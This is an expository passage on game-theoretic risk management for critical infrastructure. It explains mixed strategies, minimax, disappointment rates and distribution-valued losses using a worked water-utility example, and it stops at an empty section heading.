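# Attacker–defender games over critical infrastructure with mixed strategies and uncertain losses

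## Attackers, defenders and the use of chance

An attacker–defender game is a mathematical model of a contest between someone who protects a system and someone who may damage it. It belongs to game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The model specifies the actions available to each player and the outcome of every pair of actions. Security researchers use these games to plan how to protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water systems, gas pipelines, airports and other installations that a society cannot easily do without. No defender can guard everything all the time, so the practical problem is how to divide limited protection when the attacker may look for what is left unguarded.

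In the simplest version of the game, each pair of attacker and defender actions leads to one known loss. In practice, the same break-in at the same pumping station can lead to an afternoon's repair or a week without water, and nobody knows beforehand which it will be. A distribution-valued game therefore assigns each pair of actions a probability distribution, that is, the possible losses together with their probabilities. The underlying ideas come from ordinary game theory, which already involves a lot of randomness.

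### Two players and a table

The defender is the infrastructure provider. In *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part One)* (2015), the computer scientist Stefan Rass gives the defender a finite list of actions, such as spot checks, surveillance rounds or a decision about which risks to announce to the public. The attacker's list is also finite and consists of the threats the provider has identified. The attacker need not be a person, since these threats can include floods and fires as well as hacking. The defender prepares only for attacks on the list, which is a more important restriction than the list being finite. Rass does not consider finiteness much of a restriction, because an endless choice would overwhelm a human decision-maker anyway.

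The game can be written as a table with a row for each defence and a column for each attack. The entry a_ij is the defender's loss when defence i meets attack j. The small table below comes from *Games over Probability Distributions Revisited* (Rass, König and Schauer, 2022), with an invented water utility added to give the numbers a meaning. One unit of loss might be 100,000 euros.

| | Attack 1: break into a pumping station | Attack 2: intrude on the control network |
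|---|---|---|
| Defence 1: guard the pumping stations | 3 | 4 |
| Defence 2: monitor the control network | 6 | 2 |

The table gives the defender's losses but not the attacker's gains, which the defender usually does not know. The attacker might want ransom money, publicity or revenge. Rass therefore assumes the worst case, an attacker whose only aim is to make the defender's loss large. This makes the contest a zero-sum game, in which any outcome that is worse for the defender is better for the attacker.

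The assumption is pessimistic, as Rass accepts. A defender with good evidence about likely attacks could do better by planning for those. He argues that such evidence is scarce in security because eavesdropping, for instance, usually leaves nothing to observe, and damage may be discovered late or only in part. The strength of this argument depends on the threat. A utility with decades of records on burst pipes has little reason to model the weather as a malicious attacker, but it may know almost nothing about who is probing its control network.

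### Why a predictable defence loses

Suppose the utility always guards its pumping stations. An attacker who notices this attacks the control network and causes a loss of 4. The utility can cut that loss to 2 by monitoring the network instead, but the attacker then turns to the unguarded pumps and causes a loss of 6. If the utility goes back to guarding the pumps, the loss falls to 3, and the attacker returns to the network. No pair of fixed actions is stable, because one side can always gain by switching.

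If the utility must still commit to one row, it should compare the largest loss in each. Guarding the pumps limits the loss to 4 and monitoring the network limits it to 6, so 4 is the lowest limit a fixed defence can guarantee. An attacker who must commit to one column can guarantee a loss of at least 3 by always breaking into a pumping station, so fixed choices leave a gap between 3 and 4.

Rock-paper-scissors is a simpler example of the same problem. As Bürgin (2021) points out in *Distribution-Valued Games*, a player who commits to one gesture is easy to beat, unlike one who picks each gesture with probability one third. He also quotes a classical result on how often a stable pair of fixed actions exists. If a table of m rows and n columns is filled with independent random numbers from one continuous distribution, the probability that it contains such a pair is m!n!/(m+n−1)!, which is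 two thirds for a two-by-two table, 30% for three-by-three and about 0.01% for ten-by-ten. Real loss tables are not random numbers, so this is only a rough guide, but a provider with ten defences and ten threats should not count on finding one configuration that it can set up and leave alone.

Police at Los Angeles International Airport had too few officers to cover every road and terminal, and attackers could watch the checkpoints for weeks before choosing a target. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a program the police began using in August 2007 to randomise road checkpoints and, from that November, dog patrols. The police had asked for randomisation, and game theory added weights to the targets. A target where an attack could kill people should get more attention than one where it would only cost money, which choosing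 targets with equal probability would ignore.

### Choosing by lottery

A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action available to a player. The defender's mixed strategy is p = (p₁, …, pₙ) and the attacker's is q = (q₁, …, qₘ). The probabilities in each are zero or more and add up to 1. A pure strategy is the special case in which one probability equals 1, so the player always chooses the same action.

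If the players draw their actions independently, the pair (i, j) comes up with probability pᵢqⱼ. The expected loss, meaning the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities, is then

pᵀAq = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ a_ij,

where A is the table and the sum runs over all its cells.

The utility now looks for the p whose worst case is mildest. Let it guard the pumping stations with probability p₁ and monitor the network otherwise. Its expected loss is

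- 3p₁ + 6(1 − p₁) = 6 − 3p₁ against a break-in,
- 4p₁ + 2(1 − p₁) = 2 + 2p₁ against a network intrusion.

Raising p₁ lowers the first expected loss, 6 − 3p₁, and raises the second, 2 + 2p₁. The larger of the two is therefore smallest when they are equal, at p₁ = 0.8. The defender's optimal mixed strategy is p* = (0.8, 0.2), which gives an expected loss of 3.6 under either attack. The best fixed defence uses the same number of guards but has a worst-case expected loss of 4.

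The attacker can choose q₁, the probability of a break-in, in the same way. The expected loss is 4 − q₁ if the utility guards the pumps and 2 + 4q₁ if it monitors the network. These are equal at q₁ = 0.4, so q* = (0.4, 0.6) and the expected loss is again 3.6. The minimum loss the attacker can guarantee and the maximum the utility can hold it to, which were 3 and 4 without randomizing, are now both 3.6.

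It closes in every finite zero-sum game with numbers in its cells. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

min over p of (max over q of pᵀAq) = max over q of (min over p of pᵀAq).

On the left, the defender chooses the strategy whose maximum expected loss is smallest, hence the name minimax. On the right, the attacker chooses the strategy whose minimum expected loss is largest. Both sides equal the value of the game, v, which is 3.6 here.

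The pair (p*, q*) is an equilibrium: neither player gains by changing alone. For a defender who wants losses small, the condition reads

p*ᵀAq ≤ p*ᵀAq* ≤ pᵀAq* for every p and q.

The left inequality means that the attacker cannot raise the loss above v by abandoning q*, and the right one means that the defender cannot lower it below v by abandoning p*. (In Rass's report the inequalities point the other way, as they would for a defender who collects gains.)

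A provider mainly needs the left half of the inequality, which makes p* a security strategy, a defence chosen because it gives the best guarantee against every attack in the table. The inequality does not depend on the attacker's motives, so the guarantee holds even if the zero-sum assumption is false. A thief who cares only about copper pipe still cannot raise the utility's expected loss above 3.6. The attacker's half of the solution, q*, describes the hardest opponent to face, and is not a forecast that 60% of attacks will come through the network.

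An attacker who watches the utility for a year and works out p*, the 80–20 split, gains nothing, because both attacks cause the same expected loss. But an attacker who finds out each morning where the guards are will hit the network on four days in five, for a loss of 4, and the pumps on the fifth, for a loss of 6. The average loss is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4, which is worse than the 4 the utility would have suffered by never randomising. A randomised defence therefore depends on keeping each day's draw secret until it is too late for an attacker to exploit it.

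### The expected loss is not the loss

Nobody in this game ever loses 3.6, because no cell contains that number. When both players follow their equilibrium strategies, chance picks a cell, and the utility pays what the cell contains:

| Cell | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Guard pumps, network intrusion | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 4 |
| Guard pumps, break-in | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 3 |
| Monitor network, network intrusion | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 2 |
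| Monitor network, break-in | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 6 |

So the loss is random, although every entry in the original table was certain. It exceeds its expected value of 3.6 in the cells with losses of 4 and 6, which have a total probability of 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56. Rass, König and Schauer call the probability that a random loss X exceeds its expected value, Pr(X > E(X)), the disappointment rate. A utility that plays this game optimally and sets aside exactly 3.6 units of money or insurance per incident will have too little to cover the loss more than half the time.

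The disappointment rate, unlike the expected loss, also depends on the attacker. Against an attacker who only breaks into pumping stations, p* produces a loss of 3 with probability 0.8 and 6 with probability 0.2. Against one who only attacks the network, it produces a loss of 4 with probability 0.8 and 2 with probability 0.2. The expected loss is 3.6 in both cases, but the disappointment rate is 0.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second. The heaviest loss, 6, can occur only in the first case, where disappointment is rarer. A provider that could survive a loss of 4 but not one of 6 would therefore care very much which attacker it faced. The security strategy does not help with this, because it guarantees only the average loss.

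Rass, König and Schauer would use the disappointment rate only as a secondary goal, for example to choose among several equilibria with the same expected loss. They explain that a defender who cared only about minimising the rate could steer towards the largest possible loss, expect it, and never be disappointed.

Even in that role, the disappointment rate can jump. Suppose the utility guards its pumps every day and the attacker goes for the network 999 times in a thousand. The expected loss is 3.999, so every network intrusion, at 4, counts as a disappointment, and the rate is 99.9%. If the attacker always goes for the network, the expected loss is exactly 4, no loss exceeds it, and the rate drops to zero. The standard proofs that an equilibrium exists therefore don't apply, because they require quantities that change smoothly with the players' probabilities. Rass, König and Schauer prove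 that the jumps disappear once the cells contain loss distributions instead of single numbers, which is one of their reasons for wanting them. Their proof relies on losses that spread continuously over a range, and the rate can still jump if the cells hold only a few separate loss levels.

### Uncertainty inside the cells

Loss distributions in the cells add a second source of randomness. A cell is first drawn at random according to the two mixed strategies, and the loss is then drawn from that cell's distribution. Weighting each cell's loss distribution by the cell's probability and summing gives the distribution of the final outcome.

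A small change to the table can raise the risk of a large loss without changing the average. Suppose an intrusion on the unmonitored control network no longer causes a loss of exactly 4. Half the time the operators catch it early and the loss is 2; the other half it spreads and the loss is 6. The mean of that cell is still 4, so p*, q* and the value of 3.6 stay the same. But the probability of losing 6 has quadrupled, from 0.08 to 0.08 + 0.24 = 0.32. Meanwhile, the disappointment rate has fallen from 0.56 to 0.32, so a manager who watched only the expected loss and the disappointment rate would conclude that the situation had improved. To take the change into account, the players have to compare whole distributions, which requires a rule for deciding which of two distributions is worse.

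Rass built his 2015 report around this problem. He wrote it as a consultant to HyRiM (Hybrid Risk Management for Utility Networks), a research project funded by the European Union and led by the Austrian Institute of Technology. Utilities run pipes or power lines, the control systems that operate them and ordinary office computers, and an incident in one can spread to the others. According to the project's *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, most risk-management tools looked at one of these layers at a time, and utilities relied largely on best practice. The project sought a firmer mathematical basis without the "illusion of 'hard facts'" that comes from putting precise figures on subjective estimates, so it modelled payoffs as uncertain.

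Earlier game theory placed chance in other parts of the game. In a Bayesian game, the uncertainty concerns the opponent. The police in the Los Angeles model do not know whether they face a terrorist, a drug smuggler or a petty criminal, so they assign a probability to each. In trembling-hand models, a player may intend one move and make another by mistake. In a stochastic game, which runs over several rounds, chance governs how the situation changes from one round to the next. Some of these models, including Bayesian games, do produce random payoffs, but Bürgin notes that their equilibrium concepts reduce the payoffs to an expected value before comparing them. In the altered water-utility table, that step hides the fourfold rise in the chance of the worst loss.

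## Building the table of defences, attacks and losses

A small water utility has one inspection team and two sites to protect, a pumping station and the control centre that runs the pumps. Each day the team can inspect one site, and an attacker can strike one. The repair then costs 1, 3 or 10 million euros, with probabilities that depend on both choices:

| | A1: attack the pumping station | A2: attack the control centre |
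|---|---|---|
| D1: inspect the pumping station | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 |
| D2: inspect the control centre | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |

The three numbers in a cell are the probabilities that a repair costs 1, 3 and 10 million euros, in that order. If the team is at the pumping station and the attacker strikes the control centre, the repair has a 60% chance of costing 1 million and a 30% chance of costing 10 million. The chance of a 10-million repair is only 10% when the team is at the attacked site, compared with 20% for the station and 30% for the centre when the team is at the other site.

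The utility and the sums of money are fictitious. The probabilities come from a two-by-two example in Bürgin's thesis. His row player wants large outcomes, as the attacker does here, so his rows are the columns of this table. A real provider has to build such a table from scratch, and some of the choices involved can change which defence comes out best.

### Listing the defences and attacks

Security standards are a convenient place to start. Rass (2017), in *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part Three)*, recommends the ISO 27000 family, which catalogues threats to information systems and the measures against them, called controls. Each threat becomes a column of the table and each control becomes a row. One row should represent making no changes, so that the provider can find out whether its present protection is good enough.

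Each defence or attack in the table stands for a whole course of action. "Hack machine X" may start with a phishing email and involve several more steps, while "patch machine X" covers everything until the machine is back in service. The defences that work best as rows are actions the provider can repeat and whose effect wears off, such as inspections or security training. A permanent measure such as a firewall fits less well, because the provider cannot install it only 30% of the time.

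The modeller also has to decide how finely to divide the actions. Rass gives the example of a network of three machines in which an intruder has eight routes to full control of the target. Each route could have its own column. A broader column, such as "code injection", would leave open which machine the intruder goes for, and the losses in its cells would have to reflect that uncertainty. Suppose an expert has to estimate the loss from a code injection when staff happen to reinstall machine 1 at about the same time. If the intruder has not reached machine 1, the reinstallation achieves nothing. If the intruder is working on it, much of what they have learned about it becomes useless. If the intruder's back door already runs through it, the reinstallation may close that door. The expert cannot know which of these is true, so a sensible answer is a probability distribution over losses.

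Rass expects both lists to be quite short in practice. That is plausible for broad actions, but the lists grow quickly when each action is a complete arrangement of equipment. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models a defender who places sensors along the links of a network, within limits on cost, server load and false alarms. In its random networks with only eight nodes, checking every fixed arrangement to find the best took 56,810 evaluations on average. No panel of experts could rate a table with that many rows, so a provider that relies on expert judgement has little choice but to keep its actions broad.

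Some controls have no effect on some threats. Fire extinguishers, for example, do not protect against hacking. Rass suggests grouping threats with the controls relevant to them, which gives several small tables instead of one large one. However, separate tables cannot show how to divide one budget between fire safety and network security, so the provider has to decide that beforehand.

Rass also merges all opponents into a single attacker, which does no harm as long as only one of them acts at a time. But if a thief and a hacker might strike on the same day, the table strictly needs a column for every combination of threats, and ten threats have 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations. Rass keeps one column per threat and lets the experts allow for coincidences when they rate the damage. That is reasonable for independent accidents, but a coordinated attacker would hit two sites on purpose, and the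 provider should give that attack its own column.

### Choosing what to measure

In his 2015 report, Rass deliberately left the meaning of "damage" open, because utilities differ too much for a single definition. He mentions repair costs, the public's reaction and the reliability of the service. Larger numbers have to mean worse results, since the defender will try to make the number small. Repair costs already fit this rule, but reliability has to be reversed, so the provider can enter hours of outage in the table instead. A supply that works 99.9% of the time is out for nearly nine hours a year. For computer intrusions, Rass counts how many layers of the network the attacker has passed, numbering them from the outside in so that a higher number is worse.

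Damage to a company's reputation has no natural unit. Here Rass suggests agreeing on a few ordered loss classes before anyone rates anything, and describing each class for every kind of harm, so that all the experts mean the same thing by "high". His example has six classes:

| Class | Intellectual property lost | Reputation | Harm to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | under €500 | not noticeable | none |
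| 2, noticeable | €500 to €10,000 | noticeable loss of customers | inconvenience |
| 3, low | €10,000 to €50,000 | significant loss of customers | damage to property, no injuries |
| 4, medium | €50,000 to €200,000 | noticeable loss of market share | light injuries |
| 5, high | €200,000 to €1 million | possible loss of market lead | a severe injury, full recovery possible |
| 6, critical | over €1 million | possible bankruptcy | permanent harm to at least one customer |

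Each row of the scale treats different harms as equivalent, such as a severe injury and a loss of up to a million euros. This is a value judgement that the provider cannot settle by calculation. The class numbers only rank the harms, so class 4 is worse than class 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. The top class has no upper limit, so a 3-million-euro repair and a 10-million-euro repair are both "critical", and the water utility needs its own scale to distinguish them.

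A provider that cares about several kinds of harm needs a separate loss distribution for each kind in every cell. The water utility counts only repair costs.

### Fixing the length of a round

Rass assumes that the players meet repeatedly, but he does not say how long one round lasts. The provider has to decide this before estimating any losses, because the probabilities depend on it. If an attack every day has an independent 10% chance of causing a 10-million repair, the chance of at least one such repair in a two-day round is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. Losses in different cells can be compared only if they cover the same length of time.

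The attacker's speed limits how long a round can be. If the utility draws lots once a week and the attacker can find out by Monday evening where the team is, the attacker has six days to exploit it. A round must also be long enough for the team to move from one site to the other. In the water utility a round lasts one day, and the loss from an attack counts towards the day it happened, even if the repair takes a month.

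The table has no column for a day without an attack. Adding one would not change the solution, because an attacker who only wants to cause damage would never choose it. The losses in the table are therefore losses per attack. To set a yearly budget, the utility also needs to estimate how often attacks happen.

### Conditions on the losses

Rass places three conditions on the loss in every cell:

- The loss is at least 1.
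- The loss has an upper limit.
- The provider knows its distribution, which is either discrete (separate values, each with its own probability) or continuous with a continuous density.

The lower limit is 1 because Rass later compares distributions through high powers of the loss, and powers of numbers below 1 shrink towards zero. For example, 2¹⁰ is 1,024, but 0.5¹⁰ is about 0.001. A provider whose losses can be smaller than 1 can add the same amount to every loss in the table, or choose a smaller unit so that losses below 1 are negligible. The water utility meets the condition if it counts losses in millions of euros.

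The upper limit ensures that all those powers have finite averages. Without it, a distribution can give so much weight to enormous losses that even its mean does not exist. Some distributions that statisticians use for catastrophes have no upper limit, so the provider has to cut them off at some maximum loss.

The third condition is the most demanding. It requires knowing the probability of each possible loss from an attack, but not which loss will occur. A loss that is certain, such as a fixed fine, is the easy case, because one amount has probability 1.

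Rass believed that these conditions guaranteed that any two loss distributions could be compared under his ordering. *Remarks on the tail order on moment sequences* (2021), by Bürgin, Epperlein and Wirth, gives a counterexample with two smooth, single-peaked densities that satisfy all three conditions but cannot be ranked. In *Games over Probability Distributions Revisited*, Rass and his co-authors therefore also require the density of a continuous loss to consist of finitely many polynomial pieces. They argue that this is only a mild restriction, because such densities can approximate any continuous density on a bounded range arbitrarily closely. The problem does not arise for the water utility, which has only three possible losses.

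### Replacing the attacker's unknown aims

As in the game with single numbers, Rass replaces the attacker's unknown gains with the opposite of the defender's interests. This is practical because only the defender has to state preferences.

With numbers, this step puts a minus sign in front of each loss. The opposite of a probability distribution is less obvious, since probabilities cannot be negative. Bürgin settles on a definition in which both players receive the same outcome and rank outcomes in opposite orders. He keeps the name "zero-sum" because people recognise it, although the payoffs no longer add up to zero. This definition is simpler than the others he considers. One of those requires the two players' random payoffs always to add up to zero, but independent payoffs can do this only if both are constant. Another makes the attacker's distribution the mirror image of the defender's,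 with every loss turned into a gain of the same size. But a rule for ranking distributions need not reverse when the signs do, so both players might prefer the same outcome.

To see what the provider gains from this step, write L(p, q) for the distribution of the loss when the defender plays p and the attacker plays q, and write X ≼ Y when X is no worse for the defender than Y. Suppose the zero-sum game has an equilibrium (p*, q*). Then

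L(p*, q) ≼ L(p*, q*) for every q.

As with single numbers, this bound holds whatever the attacker's motives, because a real attacker must pick some q from the listed attacks.

The bound applies only to the equilibrium defence, p*. In his 2015 report, Rass states it for every pair of strategies, but his proof supports it only for p*. For example, in the earlier table with one number per cell, the value of the game was 3.6, but a utility that monitors its network while the attacker breaks into a pumping station loses 6. The bound also assumes that an equilibrium exists, and a game with distributions in its cells may not have one.

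In his 2017 report, Rass describes the zero-sum game as a valid worst case and says that reality can only look better. This holds only under the ranking the provider has chosen, and only if the attack is on the list and the distributions in the cells are right.

### When the attacker can watch first

So far both players choose without seeing what the other has chosen. Attackers can often watch first, as they could at Los Angeles airport. Lin and colleagues compare three versions of their sensor game:

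- Both sides choose at the same time.
- The attacker knows the probabilities with which the defender picks each arrangement of sensors, but not the arrangement in use.
- The attacker sees the arrangement itself.

Their clearest result concerns a zero-sum game with a scale factor. At every target, the defender's utility is the attacker's multiplied by −λ, where λ is a fixed positive number, whether or not the sensors detect the attack. If V is the highest expected utility the defender can secure, then

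V(arrangement seen) ≤ V(probabilities seen) = V(simultaneous).

The defender is no worse off if the attacker learns the probabilities, but can be worse off if the attacker sees the actual arrangement. In the earlier table with single numbers, for example, keeping the daily choice secret reduces the expected loss by 0.4 units per round, from the 4 that the best fixed defence guarantees to the game's value of 3.6.

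When the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, the defender can benefit from letting the attacker observe its mixed strategy. Lin and colleagues prove that a defender who publicly commits to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in the simultaneous game. The proof assumes, optimistically, that an attacker who is indifferent between two attacks picks the one the defender prefers.

These results apply when losses are ranked by expected utility. Under another ranking, the equality still holds if the game has an equilibrium and the ranking can compare any two outcomes. The strategy p* then guarantees the value of the game against every attack, and no other strategy guarantees anything better, because none can do better than that value against q*. If there is no equilibrium, this argument fails and the order of moves may matter. An attacker with only partial information about the day's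 choice falls between these cases, and the two players' choices are then no longer independent.

### Estimating the loss in a cell

For storms, floods and burst pipes, the provider can use its own records of past incidents. *Games over Probability Distributions Revisited* points to actuarial science, the mathematics of insurance, for standard distributions to fit to such data. Fitting one is convenient, but the records will contain few or no very large losses, so the estimated chance of such a loss depends heavily on which distribution the modeller chose.

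Deliberate attacks leave much less data. A provider cannot wait until it has suffered enough of them because, as Rass remarks, the losses would probably destroy it first. Records also cover only the defence in use at the time. A utility that has always inspected its pumping station may have data for row D1 but has none for row D2.

Simulation can fill cells that have no historical data. To estimate the cell for D1 and A2, the modeller fixes those two actions and lets the failure spread at random from the control centre to the pumps and on through the network. In a percolation model, for example, a failure passes along each link with a given probability. The modeller records the repair cost and repeats the run many times with fresh random draws. The share of runs that end at each cost goes into the cell. The method works for any pair of actions, but its accuracy depends on the assumptions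 about how failures spread.

Where neither records nor a simulation is available, experts have to judge, and Rass proposes surveying them. The modeller describes one pairing of a defence with an attack in detail, explains the loss classes, and asks each expert separately which class of damage to expect. The experts answer online and anonymously, so that nobody has to contradict a superior in a meeting, and they leave a cell blank if they know nothing about it. The provider can also ask people outside the company, such as customers, who may be better judges of its reputation than its managers. The modeller then enters the share of answers for each class in the cell. If one expert in ten expects a 1-million repair, eight expect 3 million and one expects 10 million, the entry is 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, as for D1 and A1.

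Rass favours combining the experts' ratings into a distribution mainly because the experts do not have to agree. Every rating has the same weight, whereas a single agreed number would hide the disagreement. He treats the share of experts who name a class as the likelihood of that class.

The last step is questionable because the spread of opinions among experts is not the same as the spread of outcomes. Suppose ten experts all believe that an attack will most likely cost 3 million, with a 10% chance of 10 million. Asked for the damage they expect, all ten answer 3 million, so the cell shows no chance of a 10-million repair, although every expert believes there is one. Conversely, if nine experts are certain of 3 million and one is certain of 10 million, the cell shows a 10% risk that none of them believes in. Asking each expert for a probability for every class and averaging the answers would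 avoid the first problem. Rass thinks it impractical to ask experts for whole distributions, but it might be manageable with only three classes.

Rass also advises removing outliers from the survey and correcting for experts who are habitually cautious or bold. This advice does not fit well with giving every rating the same weight. Removing outliers is also risky here, because the one expert who expects a 10-million repair may be the only one who knows about a weak valve.

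### Smoothing the ratings

If no expert chooses a class, it gets a probability of zero, which is a strong claim to base on ten answers. Empty classes can also make the distributions cover different ranges of losses, in which case the method Rass uses to compute a defence may not converge.

His remedy is to spread each rating over the neighbouring classes. A rating for one class also adds a little to the classes around it, with weights that come from a bell curve. The weight for a class n steps away is

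K_h(n) = (1/h) ∫ f(t/h) dt, taken from n − ½ to n + ½,

where f is the standard normal density. The number h, or bandwidth, sets how far the ratings spread. An expert who answers "3 million" presumably does not mean that every other cost is impossible, and the smoothing is a rough way to allow for that.

The result depends heavily on h. Suppose six experts expect a 1-million repair, four expect 3 million and none expects 10 million. Rass illustrates the method with bandwidths of 1 and 0.25. Applying both to these ratings, dropping whatever spills over the ends of the scale and rescaling the rest gives:

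| | 1 million | 3 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| h = 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| h = 1 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.18 |

The chance of the worst loss is 1% in one case and 18% in the other, although no expert mentioned it in either. If the provider ranks its defences by their worst outcomes, the choice of h could determine which one ranks first. Rass says there is no generally best way to choose h. He shows that the smoothed distribution approaches the true one as the number of ratings grows and h shrinks towards zero, but only if the ratings are objective samples of the real loss, which he admits they are not.

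### Cutting off long tails

A loss distribution without an upper limit must be cut off before it can go in the table. Rass picks a cut-off b, discards everything above it, and divides the remaining density by F(b), the probability of a loss no larger than b, so that the total is 1 again. If the discarded part has a probability of 0.1%, no probability changes by more than 0.1 percentage points. He concludes that the error can be made arbitrarily small.

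Cutting off the extreme tail of a loss distribution barely changes the probabilities but can greatly reduce the expected loss. For example, if an attack costs 1 million euros in 99.9% of cases and 10 billion in the rest, the expected loss is about 11 million. Cutting off the top 0.1% lowers it to 1 million, a reduction of about nine tenths.

The cut-off can also change the recommended defence. In Rass's example with two defences, two attacks and continuous losses, each player has a single best action when the cut-off is 10, but when it is 6 the defender should choose between the two defences at random, with probabilities of about 75% and 25%. He regards this as useful because it lets the provider mark the losses it cares about. For instance, a company that can absorb losses of up to 50,000 euros might set the cut-off at that amount.

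This advice can backfire, because dropping the large losses and rescaling the rest can make a cell look safer when much of its probability lay above the cut-off. If the water utility cut its table off at 3 million euros, the cell for D1 and A2 would change from 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 to about 0.86 and 0.14. The cell with the highest chance of a 10-million repair would become one of the mildest in the table. It is safer to put the cut-off above the largest loss that matters, or to group all losses above the cut-off in a top class that keeps their full probability. Every cell also needs the same cut-off. Rass shows that cutting off two distributions with unlimited tails at different points can make either one look better.

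### What small samples hide

Simulation can produce far more data than a survey, but the data can still miss rare events. Suppose 1,000 runs of one cell contain no 10-million repair. If the true probability per run is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.003, so a rate of up to about 0.3% can't be ruled out at 95% confidence. In general, the 95% upper bound after n runs without an event is roughly 3/n. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 runs without an event. This bound accounts only for sampling error. If the simulation omits the mechanism that causes the catastrophe, no number of runs will produce one.

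The estimated probabilities of events that do occur in the runs also have a margin of error. In the water utility's table, the chance of a 10-million repair is 0.1 in both cells where the team is at the right site. If each figure came from 100 runs with ten such repairs, either true probability could lie between about 5% and 18%. The two true probabilities may therefore differ, which matters for any ranking that uses a second criterion only when the first one ties.

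## From mixed strategies to a distribution of losses

Suppose the water utility tosses a coin each morning to decide which site its inspection team visits, and the attacker tosses another to decide where to strike. These strategies keep the arithmetic simple, though they may not be good ones for either side. To plan its budget, the utility needs the probability of each possible repair cost for the day (1, 3 or 10 million) before either coin is tossed.

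### Adding up the cells

Once both mixed strategies are fixed, the loss R has an outcome distribution, which is the sum of the cells' loss distributions, each weighted by the chance of its cell. If the players choose independently, the law of total probability gives

F(r) = Pr(R ≤ r) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ F_ij(r),

where pᵢqⱼ is the chance of cell (i, j) and F_ij(r) is the probability that the loss in that cell is at most r.

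With two coins, every cell has a weight of one quarter. The chance of a 10-million repair is (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1)/4 = 0.175. The same calculation gives 0.40 for a 1-million repair and 0.425 for a 3-million repair, so F(1) = 0.40, F(3) = 0.825 and F(10) = 1.

These are weighted averages of the probabilities in the cells, so they always lie within the range of those probabilities. The chance of a 10-million repair is 0.1 in the best cells and 0.3 in the worst, so it stays between those limits whatever the two players do. Randomising makes the defender harder to exploit, but it cannot reduce the chance of such a repair below 0.1.

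The formula also assumes that the distribution in a cell does not depend on how often the players choose that cell's actions. This is doubtful if the effects of an inspection last. A team that visits the pumping station four days in five will probably keep it in better repair than one that comes once a week, and an attack on a day without a visit may then do less damage than the table shows. A modeller who thinks this matters can enter whole inspection schedules as separate rows.

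The moments follow the same rule as the probabilities. The k-th moment of a loss is the expected value of the loss raised to the power k, and

E(Rᵏ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ E(R_ijᵏ),

where R_ij is the random loss in cell (i, j). For k = 1 this is the expected loss. The four cells have means of 3.5, 3.9, 4.2 and 2.1 million, which average 3.425 million. The second moment is 21.725 and the third is 186.875. Repairs costing 10 million account for 51% of the first moment, 81% of the second and 94% of the third, so the higher moments depend more and more on the worst loss.

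If every cell contains a single certain loss a_ij, the mean of the outcome distribution is Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ a_ij, which is the usual payoff pᵀAq of a game with numbers in its cells. Rass remarks in his 2015 report that certain losses turn his formula into this payoff, but strictly they turn it into a distribution with this payoff as its mean. Bürgin adds that the two models coincide if the players also rank outcomes by their expected values. If the players rank outcomes more cautiously, the game is different even with the same certain losses.

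### How much of the uncertainty comes from the players

The variance measures how widely the loss spreads around its mean. Here it is 21.725 − 3.425² ≈ 9.99. It does not follow the simple rule for moments, because averaging the variances of the cells would leave out the differences between their means. The complete formula has two parts:

Var(R) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ Var(R_ij) + Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ (m_ij − m)²,

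where m_ij is the mean of cell (i, j) and m is the overall mean. For the utility, the cells have these values:

| Cell | Mean | Variance | Squared distance from 3.425 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team at station, attack on station | 3.5 | 5.05 | 0.006 |
| Team at station, attack on control centre | 3.9 | 16.29 | 0.226 |
| Team at control centre, attack on station | 4.2 | 8.76 | 0.601 |
| Team at control centre, attack on control centre | 2.1 | 7.29 | 1.756 |
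| Average | 3.425 | 9.35 | 0.65 |

About 94% of the variance therefore comes from the spread of losses within cells. In the earlier game, where each cell held a single number, all the variance came from the players' choices.

Even perfect knowledge of the attacker's plans would leave this utility with much of its uncertainty. If it always learned the target in time and sent the team there, its expected loss would fall from 3.425 to 2.8 million and the variance from 9.99 to 6.66, but one attack in ten would still lead to a 10-million repair. To reduce that risk further, the utility would have to change the cells themselves, for example by keeping spare pumps.

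### A mixture, not an average

Only one cell of the table comes up in a round, and the utility incurs the whole loss from that cell and nothing from the others. When the losses are random, the outcome distribution is therefore a mixture of the cells' distributions, weighted by the cell probabilities. The notation pᵀAq can be misread as a weighted average of the losses themselves. An average of independent losses has a different distribution, which requires an operation called convolution, as Bürgin explains.

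Suppose someone instead draws an independent loss from each of the four cells and averages them. The mean is again 3.425 million, so checking the expected loss would not reveal the mistake. But the variance is only 2.34, less than a quarter of the correct figure. The average reaches 10 million only if all four losses do, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0006. The correct probability is 0.175, nearly 300 times as high.

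In *HyRiM*, Rass and König describe software for the statistics language R that performs the calculation correctly. For any pair of mixed strategies, it mixes the cells' distributions point by point along the loss scale, then reports the mean, the variance and several quantiles. In one of their examples, the mean loss is 4.68, but one loss in ten exceeds 8.68. A provider can use the software to examine a defence it is already considering, without solving the game.

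The formula requires the defender to draw one action at random and carry it out in full. *Games over Probability Distributions Revisited* also suggests reading a mixed strategy as a way to divide a budget, but dividing the team between sites is different from sending the whole team to one site chosen at random. If half the inspectors spend every day at each site, the damage from an attack may not resemble the damage with a full team present or with no team. The utility would need to add a third row for the divided team and estimate its losses separately.

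### When the choices are not independent

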